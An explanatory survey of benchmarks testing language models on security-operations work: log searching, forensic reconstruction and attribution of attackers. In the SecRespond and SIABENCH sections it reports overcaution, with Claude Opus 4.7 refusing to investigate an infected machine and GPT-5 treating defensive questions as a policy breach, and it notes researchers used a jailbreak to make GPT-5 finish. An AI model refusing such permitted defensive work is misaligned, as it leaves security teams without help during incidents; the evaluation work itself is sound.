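Analysts in a working SOC have to find the relevant logs themselves. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this too. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, staged eight attacks, all modelled on real ones, at a fictional company whose systems run on Microsoft's cloud. They collected 57 tables of logs covering things like logins, emails and activity on individual computers. The model writes database queries, reads the results and writes more queries, for up to 25 turns. It isn't told how the tables are laid out, so it has to work that out too.

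The researchers generated 7,542 questions and used 589 of them for testing. They built each question from two alerts in the same attack. The first alert and some details connected to it became the background, and a detail connected to the second alert became the answer. In one case, the model had to start from a user's login and find an account's ID number. It found the ID through two tables of email records, a longer route than the researchers' own.

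A model gets 1 point for the right answer. A wrong answer gets partial credit if it contains findings from earlier steps of the solution. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, and each earlier step is worth 0.4 times the step after it. If the route from the clerk's alert to the backup server has four steps, and a model names the wrong server but reports the three earlier findings correctly, it scores 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624.

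The best average in the paper's later version was 0.606, by Claude Opus 4.5, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o had scored 0.293. These averages include partial credit, so if Claude Opus 4.5 earned any, it answered fewer than 60.6% of the questions correctly. Scores also varied by attack: the best model scored 0.825 on a case of email fraud, but no model got above 0.506 on a long phishing intrusion in which the attackers also stole passwords. Models whose queries ran successfully more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.86), so some of the difficulty lay in handling an unfamiliar database rather than recognising an attack.

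The most detailed criticism of ExCyTIn-Bench is *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* by SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, which sells security software. SentinelLABS objects that all the data comes from one fictional company with tidy logs and eight well-studied attacks. One language model wrote the questions, another marked the answers, and the results are reported without a margin of error. SentinelLABS also argues that the hardest part of an investigation is deciding what to ask, and the benchmark gives the model the questions.

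Wu and colleagues partly answer some of these objections. They checked the marking by hand, and they say each attack has its own randomly generated background activity, which makes eight separate environments, but that doesn't make the logs any messier. The objection about the questions seems to me the most serious for a SOC, because every question presupposes an attack, so the test can't measure false alarms. However, the best score SentinelLABS cites, 0.368, comes from an earlier version of the paper, and newer models have done much better.

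### When nobody says what to look for

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar), released in April 2026, tested whether a model could find an attack without questions to guide it. Each model received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records from a simulated company under attack, and had to find the malicious events and submit their exact times. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, it also received a short threat briefing and could run up to 50 queries. The simulated attacks combine 105 recorded attack procedures into 26 campaigns, with changed dates, machine names and addresses so that a model can't recognise the recordings from its training.

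Every model did badly. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no run found them all. Chona and colleagues set the pass mark at half of the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic (a broad stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords). Claude Opus 4.6 reached that mark on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

In press coverage of the same benchmark, *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, ranging from 63% for its best tactic to 25% for data collection. This is much higher than the 3.8% overall share, probably because a few kinds of activity produce most of the malicious records, which would pull down the overall share but not the average across tactics. An investigator doesn't need every record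 of a password-guessing program at work, so the 3.8% understates how well the models would do in practice, though 25% for data collection is still poor.

Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at about 2% of the events, and often marked the task as complete while they still had queries left. A model doesn't know how many malicious events there are, so after finding three it can't easily tell whether there are more. At the wholesaler, an agent that stopped after the three laptops and the file server would have left the intruder on the backup server.

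Cost also varied enormously. Black Hat MEA gives $17.98 per run for Claude Opus 4.6, $1.07 for GPT-5 and $0.19 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI agents for security teams, and Kumar is its chief executive. Simbian argues that models need a sophisticated harness to do this work, and says it has reached 95% accuracy in its customers' systems with some of these techniques. The benchmark ran the models in a simple loop without such a harness, so poor results support its sales pitch. The 95% comes from different data and probably a different task, so it can't be compared with the 3.8%. Another weakness is that Chona and colleagues derived the scoring key from rules written in Sigma, a public format for detection rules, so ordinary detection software running the same rules might find many of the events without a language model.

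The benchmark's findings on early stopping are more useful than its scores, which may already be out of date. Claude Fable 5 did far better on the log-search test by Kassianik and colleagues, although that test asked specific questions.

### Does searching explain the missed attacks?

The models in AuditBench raised too many false alarms, while the triage agents in ALERT-BENCH (Tsegai et al.) closed at least 40% of the attack alerts. This may be because the AuditBench models received the relevant log lines and the ALERT-BENCH agents had to search for them. A model that reads a page of suspicious activity tends to flag something, and one whose searches find nothing tends to close the case.

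If that were the whole story, models that receive their evidence should raise more false alarms and models that search should miss more attacks. The results don't line up that neatly:

| Test and model | Evidence | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench triage, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Supplied | 0 of 10 | 134 of 166 harmless portions |
| AuditBench triage, GPT-5 | Supplied | 0 of 10 | 15 of 166 harmless portions |
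| ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1 (Direct-Prompt) | Searched | 91 of 225 alerts | 1 of 1,022 harmless alerts |
| SIR-Bench, Amazon's agent | Searched | 14 of 475 | 85 of 319 harmless cases |
| Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 | Supplied | 12 of 39 | 3.3 a day |
| Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 | Searched | 9 of 39 | Nearly three times as many |

Amazon's agent searched for its evidence and still escalated more than a quarter of the harmless cases. Canale's two results are the most informative because the model and the attacks were the same in both. They go against the explanation, since searching led to fewer misses but more false alarms.

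Having more data to search makes the evidence harder to find. Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by changing what the database contained. GPT-4o scored 0.459 with only the table of alerts, 0.260 with the alerts and the raw logs, and 0.213 with the raw logs alone. The size of the drop overstates the problem, because they built the questions from the alerts. But the alerts were still in the database after they added the raw logs, so missing evidence doesn't explain the fall to 0.260.

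Models can get the answer wrong even when they are given the evidence. GPT-5 missed 22 of the 24 lateral movements in AuditBench even though its input included the relevant lines. Wang and colleagues gave eight models matching entries from audit, application and network logs. Each model had to judge whether the entries showed an attack's preparation, execution or results, or too little to tell. The best model was right 44% of the time, while guessing would have scored 25%.

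How readily a model flags things seems to depend more on the model and its instructions. On the same log lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised nine times as many false alarms at triage as GPT-5, and the rewritten prompt removed many of the false alarms in AuditBench with the evidence unchanged. Some tasks also encourage a model to report an attack more than others do. Anand and colleagues asked their models to identify exfiltration in a set of logs, which encourages them to find some, even though the first version of the prompt told them not to make anything up. An agent that has to choose between escalating and dismissing an alert gets no such encouragement.

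So the need to search probably explains some of the missed attacks but almost none of the false alarms. Settling this would require giving one model the same alerts twice with the same instructions, once with the labelled lines and once with only a search tool. Canale came closest to this test, but there the detection software chose which events to supply and may have left out some that mattered.

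### Mistaking correlation for cause

A model that finds the right log entries can still misread how they relate. Two events that happen together may or may not have a common cause. Palcuie (2026) described this problem from experience in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference in March 2026. Palcuie is a reliability engineer at Anthropic and uses Claude to investigate failures in the company's services. These are mostly faults rather than attacks, but the work is similar because the investigator also has to find the explanation in the logs.

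Claude is very good at reading logs. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Uses Claude for Its Own Incident Response* describes a New Year's Eve when Anthropic's servers were returning errors and Claude Opus 4.5 found an unhandled exception, a fault the code had no way of dealing with. In another case, Claude spotted a fraud that the team would otherwise have missed, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

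Claude is much less reliable at working out why something happened. The same summary describes a fault in a KV cache, which stores a language model's intermediate results so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Claude diagnosed a shortage of capacity. The servers presumably were overloaded, but because losing the cache had given them more work to do. A team that accepted the diagnosis would have added servers and left the fault in place.

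The same mistake could hide an attack. Suppose the wholesaler's file server starts its nightly backup at 02:30, ten minutes before it sends four gigabytes to an outside address. A model that assumes the backup caused the transfer will dismiss the theft as routine. An analyst would have to check where the backup normally goes, which isn't recorded in that night's log.

Palcuie's evidence is one engineer's experience with Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer current, and it reached the public partly through other people's summaries. Palcuie works at Anthropic, though, and so has little reason to exaggerate Claude's weaknesses. AuditBench also offers some support. In 17 of the 19 false alarms shared by most of the models it tested, the models' reasoning relied on the sequence of events. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, saw the Windows desktop program start a script runner, which started two scripts,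 and treated that chain as the core of the suspicious activity. DARPA's records label the activity as harmless.

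## How well do models reconstruct what happened on a compromised system?

A disk image is a complete copy of a computer's storage. On the clerk's laptop it would hold the attachment, the intruder's scheduled task, the times at which files changed, and often the remains of deleted files. A memory dump copies what the computer was working on at one moment, including running programs, open connections and sometimes malicious code that was never saved to the disk. Switching the laptop off erases its memory, and this evidence with it. A network capture records the traffic between machines, including which machines exchanged data and how much, though encryption usually hides the content.

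To build a timeline, the forensic specialist extracts every timestamped event, converts the times to one time zone and sorts them. Any step that matters then needs support from a second source, because an intruder can forge the time on a file. If the file server's log shows four gigabytes leaving at 02:40, the network capture should show the same transfer and its destination.

### Questions about captured evidence

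*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABENCH, which tests models on this kind of evidence. Its 25 cases, which include ransomware, phishing and compromised servers, come from free exercises on three websites that train security analysts. The cases contain 229 questions, such as which address ran a port scan (a search for open services on a machine).

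The team tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Each worked as an agent on a Linux computer with forensic tools, running a command, reading a summary of the output and choosing the next command. It had to answer each question or give up before receiving the next. The table gives the average share of questions answered correctly per case for three of the models.

| Evidence | Difficulty | Cases (questions) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
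|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory dumps and disk images | Easy | 4 (29) | 87% | 86% | 77% |
| | Medium | 2 (16) | 85% | 82% | 65% |
| | Hard | 1 (15) | 33% | 27% | 53% |
| Malicious files and code | Easy | 2 (11) | 82% | 92% | 80% |
| | Medium | 3 (23) | 81% | 76% | 79% |
| | Hard | 1 (12) | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Network captures | Easy | 3 (25) | 88% | 93% | 83% |
| | Medium | 4 (52) | 86% | 85% | 60% |
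| | Hard | 1 (10) | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Phishing emails, phishing kits and logs | Easy | 3 (25) | 94% | 86% | 83% |
| | Medium | 1 (11) | 55% | 64% | 73% |
| All | | 25 (229) | 82% | 81% | 71% |

GPT-4o averaged 58%, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, 7%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 cases, and GPT-5 in 5, although average accuracy was above 80%. Each case has about nine questions, so if each answer had an independent 82% chance of being right, a model would get every question right in about four cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in twice as many because its errors were concentrated in some of the cases.

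Each "hard" row covers a single case, so the fall from 85% to 33% on memory dumps may come from one awkward exercise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, correctly answered 8 of the 15 questions in that exercise, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered only 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got everything right on the hard network case. Jajodia and colleagues chose the exercises to match what a junior analyst should be able to do, but they didn't have analysts answer the same questions, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model does better or worse than a junior analyst.

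### Why the models failed

Errors cluster mainly because later questions depend on earlier ones. A model that can't extract a malicious PDF from a network capture will also fail every question about what the PDF does. Errors carried over from earlier questions were the leading cause of failure for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and faulty commands were the second for GPT-5. Similarly, a wrong entry point in a timeline can make everything after it wrong.

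Newer models also fail differently. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of questions and answered 19% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% and answered 15% wrongly, so about three-quarters of its failures were wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 11% wrongly. When a model gives up, the specialist knows there is work left to do, but they may add a wrong answer to the timeline without checking it.

Weaker models often took shortcuts. When asked which address had run a port scan, GPT-4o mini compared traffic volumes and named the scan's target. When Jajodia and colleagues then asked whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, which address was responsible, the model counted connections to each port and named the right machine.

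Open questions don't always help. Another question originally asked for the full address of the PHP file (a type of web page) that the attacker had visited, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it in a memory dump. When the question was reworded to ask whether the attacker had visited any address pointing to a file, the model searched for endings such as .exe and .zip, found nothing relevant and eventually gave up. In a real investigation nobody knows beforehand that the file is a PHP page, so the second result is probably closer to what the wholesaler could expect.

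The team ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on every case to measure consistency. Scores varied little for most kinds of evidence, but GPT-4o's varied more on medium and hard cases. The models used different commands from run to run, and one mistaken command could change the final answer. The team did not repeat this test with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

SIABENCH also contains 135 alerts, each with a recording of about 10,000 packets (the small units in which networks carry data). GPT-5 recognised 52 of the 55 real attacks and dismissed all 80 harmless alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54 attacks and dismissed 73 of the harmless alerts. GPT-4o mini recognised 47 attacks but dismissed only 46 of the harmless alerts, which would leave a team with 34 false alarms to check.

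These are some of the best triage results for any model, but the test was fairly easy. A hundred of the alerts come from a dataset that stores attack traffic and ordinary traffic in separate files, so the model never had to find an attack among normal activity. Eighty correct dismissals in a row are also compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. If one alert in a hundred is real, that rate would mean about four false alarms for every real attack.

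### Intrusions that raised no alert

*SecRespond* gives the model a copy of a compromised machine's disk and asks for a full report rather than answers to set questions, so the model has to decide what to investigate. The model also receives alerts from a security product and the results of scans for software flaws and weak settings. Researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology set up ten cloud machines, which they call ranges, and attacked each one over the network. They chose the mix of attacks after studying 372 cloud machines that real attackers had broken into.

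Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions raised alerts. The rest left only changed files and settings. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints covering what a good report should contain. A model earns detection points for finding a problem, citing evidence and linking it to the right cause, and planning points for a correct and complete clean-up.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 23 models, with 79.0% of the detection points and 65.7% of the planning points. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines.

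Models' results with and without alerts differed most clearly on a machine running Jenkins, a program that developers use to build and test software. The attacker got in through an administration page that needed no password and installed a program that mines cryptocurrency. Five alerts covered the break-in, the mining program, its outgoing connection, a new account with administrator rights and a scheduled task. Most models found all of these, but most missed three other ways back in that had raised no alert: a planted program that gives any user administrator rights, a setting that loads the attacker's code into other programs, and a change to the list of users who may act as administrator.

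Models sometimes find an attacker's changes even when no alert covers them. On a machine running the Redis database, the two alerts covered only a remote-control connection, but most models still found the login key and the startup service that the attacker had planted. The attacker had broken in by making Redis write that key, so anyone tracing the break-in would come across it. On another machine, which the attacker had entered through a flaw in the Log4j software, every model outside the GPT family missed a planted login key.

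The models averaged 75.4% on detecting malicious files, programs and connections, and 58.8% on detecting mechanisms that let an attacker back in. A conventional disk scanner scored 43.6% and 2.1%. The gap between the models' two scores is the nearest substitute for comparing problems with and without alerts, which the paper doesn't total separately. The comparison is rough because some of the mechanisms did raise alerts.

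Much of the gap seems to come from models not searching in the right places. The team gave some models a general routine from Alibaba's incident responders, which listed places to search but contained no information about the ten machines. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of ways for an attacker to get back in rose from 68% to 88%, which would be unlikely if the model couldn't recognise them. The routine also lowered detection by GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, by 12 percentage points on one machine and 11 on another, probably because the model stopped when it reached the end of the list.

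All 23 models did worse at planning the clean-up than at detection. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on planning. The models usually gave a correct first step, such as stopping the malicious program, but often left out changing the stolen passwords, blocking the outgoing connection or checking that the company's own services still worked. At the wholesaler, such a plan would clean the laptop but leave the administrator's stolen password working.

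Claude Opus 4.7 also refused to investigate one machine, which a self-copying program had infected. The team left that machine out of the model's average. Counting the refusal as zero would lower the model's detection score from 79.0% to 71.1% and move it from first place to eighth. GPT-5 treated SIABENCH's defensive questions as a breach of its usage policy, and Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions) to make it finish. An ordinary security team may not be able to do this during an incident.

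Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, marked the SecRespond reports. None of them noticeably favoured its own family, and a human expert who marked 60 checkpoints blind was within one point of the models' scores 98% of the time, so the marking is probably sound. The larger limitation is that neither SecRespond nor SIABENCH includes newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Detection scores rose from 69.5% to 79.0% across three versions of Claude Opus, so newer models may do better.

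### Reading an attack from network traffic

Sometimes a network capture is all the investigators have. *CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on captures of 30 staged attacks, mostly on web services. The agent had to name the software under attack, give the flaw's number in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), and judge whether the attack had succeeded. Twenty of the attacks came from an earlier test, CFA-bench, and the other ten used flaws disclosed in 2025.

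| Agent and model | Attacks | Software named correctly | Flaw identified | Outcome judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA-bench's best agent, GPT-4o | 20 older | 42% | 14% | 13% |
| CyberSleuth, GPT-4o | 20 older | 67% | 45% | 62% |
| CyberSleuth, GPT-5 | 20 older | 80% | 68% | 78% |
| CyberSleuth, GPT-5 | 10 from 2025 | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Fumero and colleagues credit CyberSleuth with raising the share of flaws identified from 14% to 68%, but part of that gain came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5. With GPT-4o in both agents, the share rose to 45%. In the new design, one model summarises each network conversation separately, and another draws conclusions from the summaries and from web searches. This kept the investigation focused, but the second model can't check the capture for anything the summaries left out.

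The captures were also simpler than real ones, containing only unencrypted traffic between the attacker and the service. On ten recordings of ordinary browsing, CyberSleuth reported no attacks but flagged possible password guessing in two, where the researchers had deliberately mistyped passwords to imitate a forgetful user. They count these flags as accurate observations, though a SOC would probably count them as false alarms.

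Twenty-five volunteers, only five of whom claimed high expertise, rated CyberSleuth's reports at about 4.3 out of 5 for completeness, usefulness and logic. They saw reports on only four attacks, all of which the agent had investigated successfully, so their ratings can't show whether a reader would spot a bad report.

### How a web server became a Cisco firewall

Fumero and colleagues also published the steps that led to a wrong finding in one CFA-bench case. In this case, an attacker targeted a web server running Apache 2.4.49 with directory traversal requests, which use "../" in a web address to reach files outside the website's folder.

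In an early version of the system, a lead model, GPT-4o, directed a helper that ran searches on the capture. The lead had the helper retrieve the attacker's requests. The helper reported the traversal attempts and the files they targeted, including the server's list of user accounts, but not the name of the server software. The lead then searched the web for "web service directory traversal vulnerability". The results covered many unrelated products, and the lead picked CVE-2020-3452, a flaw in Cisco's ASA firewall. It had the helper retrieve the server's replies, which contained the stolen files, only after picking that flaw. It reported a successful attack on a Cisco ASA.

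The report would have been convincing because it was right about the type of attack and its success, but the capture contradicted the rest. In another run on the same capture, the helper noticed that the server identified itself as Apache/2.4.49, and the lead then named the correct flaw. In the failed run, the lead used the server's replies only to confirm that the attack had worked.

A reader could have noticed that nothing the report cited from the capture mentioned Cisco. Opening one of the server's replies, or checking whether the company had a Cisco firewall at that address, would probably have revealed the mistake. A team that believed the report would have looked for a firewall to update and left the Apache server open to the same attack.

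Invented evidence is easier to check. Given ten training captures of malware infections, CyberSleuth correctly named the victim's machine and account in nine, but in two it made up the internet address of the server controlling the malware. A team that blocked the invented address would have left the real connection open. Searching the capture for the address would have exposed the error, because an invented address normally won't be there. It is unclear which two infections these errors belong to, because several rows of the published results name malware that the paper elsewhere assigns to a different capture.

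Such checks are harder when the report doesn't tie its claims to evidence. Cyber Triage, a maker of forensic software, ran a 2026 challenge for examples of AI in investigations. The company found it hard to tell whether the submitted results were accurate, or what the AI had contributed beyond ordinary forensic tools. In Find Evil!, a competition for forensic agents run by SANS, one judge singled out the emphasis on evidence and reproducibility. Blackard (2026) writes in *From Alert to Evidence*, a SANS research paper on AI agents in forensic triage, that the usefulness of language models in this work is still uncertain, and that many tools offer only a summary or one set of observations where an investigation needs more.

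### Had the models seen the answers?

Jajodia and colleagues used public write-ups to establish the correct answers for every case in SIABENCH. A model may have been trained on these write-ups and could repeat an answer without examining the evidence. The log-search test by Kassianik and colleagues has the same weakness.

Jajodia and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash paraphrase the case descriptions, removed the names of companies and people, and gave the files neutral names such as "capture.pcap". They also dropped questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family. But a model that had memorised a solution might still recognise an unusual internet address inside a renamed file. Chona and colleagues guarded against this by altering the recordings themselves.

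The stronger check for contamination used exercises published after the models' training data ended. On seven of these, all network cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41 of 68 questions correctly (60%) and GPT-4o answered 25 (37%). On four more recent exercises with 20 questions in total, GPT-5 answered 17 correctly and GPT-4o answered 15. Jajodia and colleagues conclude that contamination had little influence, because the models ranked in the same order as on the main test.

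The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. If every model had seen the solutions, all the scores could be too high without any change in the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored lower on the seven new exercises than on the network cases in the main test, where they averaged 69% and 51%. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could harder exercises. GPT-4o scored 37% on one set of new exercises and 75% on the other, so differences in difficulty could hide a fairly big effect of memorised answers.

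CyberSleuth's results on the 2025 flaws have a similar problem. GPT-5 did better on them than on the older attacks, but this may not rule out memorisation as the source of its scores, because the new captures may have been easier. They contain between 19 and 135 packets, while some of the older ones contain thousands, and large captures were among the hardest for the agents.

Fumero and colleagues found signs that models relied on prior knowledge. OpenAI's o3 searched the web in only about half of its runs and often named the correct flaw when no search result had mentioned it. Using prior knowledge is legitimate in a real investigation, since knowing about published flaws is part of an investigator's job. It becomes a problem when the model confidently names a flaw that doesn't fit the evidence, and some volunteers who read o3's reports found them overconfident.

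SecRespond avoids published solutions because its team built and attacked the machines itself. The flaws were still public, and the team thinks the Log4j machine was the easiest because the models already knew that flaw well. The team has since put the benchmark online, so models trained after July 2026 may have seen it.

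## Can models tell who was behind an attack?

By the end of the week, the wholesaler's investigators know what the intruder did, and the managers want to know who it was. The investigators could check their earlier answers against a disk, a memory dump or a log, but no file at the wholesaler contains the intruder's name. Attribution therefore rests mostly on how much this break-in resembles others that analysts have already blamed on somebody.

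GPT-5 correctly picked the group behind an attack in 39% of cases in one published test and 89% in another. The tests set different tasks, and neither puts the model in the same position as the wholesaler's investigators.

### From a machine to an operator to a sponsor

The intruder sent four gigabytes to an outside address, which identifies a computer but not the person using it. A hosting company may have rented the computer to a customer who gave a false name, or the computer may belong to another victim, with the intruder using it as a relay.

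To identify the operator, the person or team who carried out the break-in, investigators compare it with earlier ones. They look at techniques, such as entering by email attachment and setting a scheduled task to restart a program every morning. They also look at tools, including code that recurs across malicious programs, and at infrastructure, since an operator may register domain names or security certificates in the same way each time. The language in phishing emails and in programmers' notes in the code can help too. Investigators guess at motive from the choice of victim and from what the intruder took. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts join these clues into a graph that links incidents, so a judgment about one break-in can carry over to others.

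The sponsor is whoever ordered or paid for the attack. A criminal gang may have no sponsor, and a state may hire contractors. Investigators can rarely identify the sponsor from logs. They usually need payment records, intercepted messages or a witness, none of which the wholesaler will have.

### Shared tools, several names and planted clues

A "group" in this field is a label that analysts give to a set of break-ins that seem to have the same operator. Security companies see different victims, so they draw the sets differently and invent their own names. The Russian group APT28 is also called Fancy Bear, and APT36 is also called Transparent Tribe. Malware families can have several names too, such as PlugX, which is also called Korplug. Meng and colleagues think this confusion does little harm to attribution, because the underlying links to servers and methods stay the same whatever the label.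 That is probably right for an analyst working from the evidence, but a program that marks a model's answers by comparing names may reject a correct answer that uses a different name for the same group.

Shared tools can make different groups look like one, because groups copy published attack code, buy from the same sellers and rent from the same hosting companies. Meng and colleagues describe two intrusions through a flaw in F5 network equipment. Both intruders used the same public attack script and, for a while, addresses from the same "bulletproof" host, a company that ignores complaints about its customers. An automated attribution system treated both intrusions as the work of one group, although the malicious programs and the target industries differed.

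One of those intruders had also copied the other's working rhythm and the patterns in its network traffic. This is a false flag, a clue planted to incriminate somebody else. The best-known case is Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its makers imitated programs that analysts associated with Lazarus, a North Korean group. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

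### How much one clue is worth

Suppose three groups could have broken into the wholesaler. Based on the type of victim and how the attacker got in, the investigators estimate a 50% probability that it was group A, 30% that it was B and 20% that it was C. They then identify the tool that read the stored passwords. In past cases, the tool was used in 60% of A's attacks, 30% of B's and 10% of C's.

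Bayes' rule multiplies each group's starting probability by the chance of finding the tool if that group did it, then divides each product by their total so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for A, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for B, and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for C. Their total is 0.41, so A's probability rises to 0.30 / 0.41, or about 73%.

Now suppose B and C try to mislead investigators, who they know associate the tool with A, by planting a copy in 30% of their attacks. B already uses the tool in 30% of its attacks and plants it in 30% of the remaining 70%, so 51% of its attacks contain the tool. For C, the share is 10% plus 30% of 90%, or 37%.

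| Group | Starting probability | Tool found in its attacks | Probability after finding the tool | Tool found, with planting | Probability after finding the tool, with planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 73% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 22% | 51% | 29% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 5% | 37% | 14% |

The tool is now weak evidence against A. If B and C planted it in every attack, finding it would lower A's probability from 50% to 37.5%. The clue's value depends on how often other groups leave it, which investigators know much less well than A's habits. Any estimate of the planting rate is close to a guess, because successful false flags are recorded as attacks by A.

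Investigators can also easily count the same clue twice. If two reports blame A and both rely on this tool, investigators may treat them as separate evidence. Applying the original percentages twice gives A a probability of 86%, although nobody has found anything new. A language model may be prone to this mistake because its training text can contain one company's finding and dozens of articles repeating it.

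The calculation also assumes that A, B or C did it. If there is a 20% chance that the intruder belongs to a group nobody has described, the probabilities for A, B and C before the tool is found fall to 40%, 24% and 16%. If 30% of attacks by such unknown groups contain the tool, finding it raises the probability of A to about 62%. Someone who reads only the answer "group A" can't tell whether its probability was 57%, 62% or 86%.

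### Naming a group from a written report

In the usual test, a model reads a report on a real attack, with the attacker's name removed, and must identify the attacker. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) includes this among several threat-intelligence tasks. Its authors had criticized earlier benchmarks for mainly testing memory. Much of the later work follows their design.

*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) updated an earlier test with 100 reports from security companies and blogs. GPT-5 rewrote each report as a list of behaviours, replacing the group's name with "they". Human reviewers then looked for remaining clues to the group's identity, such as a phrase identifying the attackers as Russian military intelligence. GPT-5 named the right group 39% of the time, GPT-4o 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31%, and the small open model Qwen3-4B 15%.

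With 100 cases, GPT-5's 39% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 49%, so the ranking of the three large models means little. On a smaller, publicly released subset, GPT-5 and GPT-4o tied at 30%.

The marking rules matter more than these gaps between models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on CTIBench and AthenaBench. CTIBench has a strict score that requires an exact match and a lenient one that also accepts other names for the group and related groups. AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. Differences between these rules changed attribution scores by up to 70 percentage points.

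The two benchmarks also ranked the ten models differently on attribution. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), was 0.24. This means the benchmarks put roughly 62% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a security team chose a model by its attribution score, the choice would therefore depend partly on how the benchmark marked answers.

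Answer keys also contain mistakes. Berriche and colleagues selected questions, across all kinds of security task, where at least half of the models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. An automated check of 998 of these questions against official sources found that the key was wrong in 238. Most of the selected questions came from AthenaBench, though not necessarily from its attribution task. Berriche and colleagues rightly warn that this is not an error rate for whole benchmarks, since they chose questions that looked suspicious.

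The benchmark's own standardised marking gives no credit to a model that mentions several candidates without settling on one. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it is a drawback for attribution, because an investigator with weak evidence should sometimes decline to name a single culprit.

### Giving the model a library or special training

In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) describe a system that searches 2,199 older threat reports for the passages most similar to the case being investigated. A separate model checks whether the passages are relevant, and a final one names the most likely group and explains the choice. Rani and Shukla tested the system on 30 reports published after the models' training data ended, with web search switched off so that it couldn't find the answers online. GPT-4o first turned each report into a structured list of techniques, addresses, malware, tools and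 dates, which is closer than a finished report to what an analyst might have.

With GPT-4o making the final judgment, the system's first choice was the right group in 19 of the 30 cases (63%), and its top two choices included the right group in 22 (73%). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 16 (53%) and 20 (67%). The system identified the country behind the group much more often. Its first choice was right in 26 cases with GPT-4o and 25 with Claude, and with Claude its top two always included the right country. Guessing the country is much easier because there are more than 150 known groups and far fewer countries that run them.

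These figures are generous because a case counted as correct if any of three attempts was right. GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 21%, if it got each successful case right only once, to 63%, if its answers never varied. The sample of thirty cases is also small.

In *CYLENS*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained models for threat intelligence. The version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned from about 115,000 reports that other language models had written from public databases of software flaws. On threats disclosed in the two months before the test, it named the actor correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 55% for OpenAI's o1. A version with 1 billion parameters reached 80%.

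Liu and colleagues conclude that specialised training is necessary, but their test may instead measure familiarity with its own sources. Its cases come from places such as Oracle's security alerts, Red Hat's bug tracker and software mailing lists, which describe flaws in programs and don't usually investigate who attacked whom. In one example, about the Log4Shell flaw in the Log4j software, the expected actor was Mirai, a family of malware that takes over devices. Liu and colleagues treat the o1 model's answer, "outside attacker", as a failure to identify the actor. The answer was vague, but many unconnected attackers exploited Log4Shell, so the question hardly has one right answer.

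The team excluded threats connected with the test cases from the training data, but their system can search the web while it works and may find a page that names the group. A 1-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be twice as good as GPT-4o at weighing evidence. It seems more likely that the model learned which names these databases attach to which flaws.

Meng and colleagues made the task easier by offering a list of candidates. Their test had about 2,100 items.

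| Test | What the model receives | What it has to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AthenaBench (Alam and colleagues) | A published report without the group's name | Name the group | GPT-5 39%, GPT-4o 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31% |
| AURA (Rani and Shukla) | Details from a recent report, and a library of older ones | Name the group, with three attempts | GPT-4o 63%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53% |
| CyLens (Liu and colleagues) | A newly disclosed threat | Name the actor | CyLens-8B 84%, o1 55%, GPT-4o 40% |
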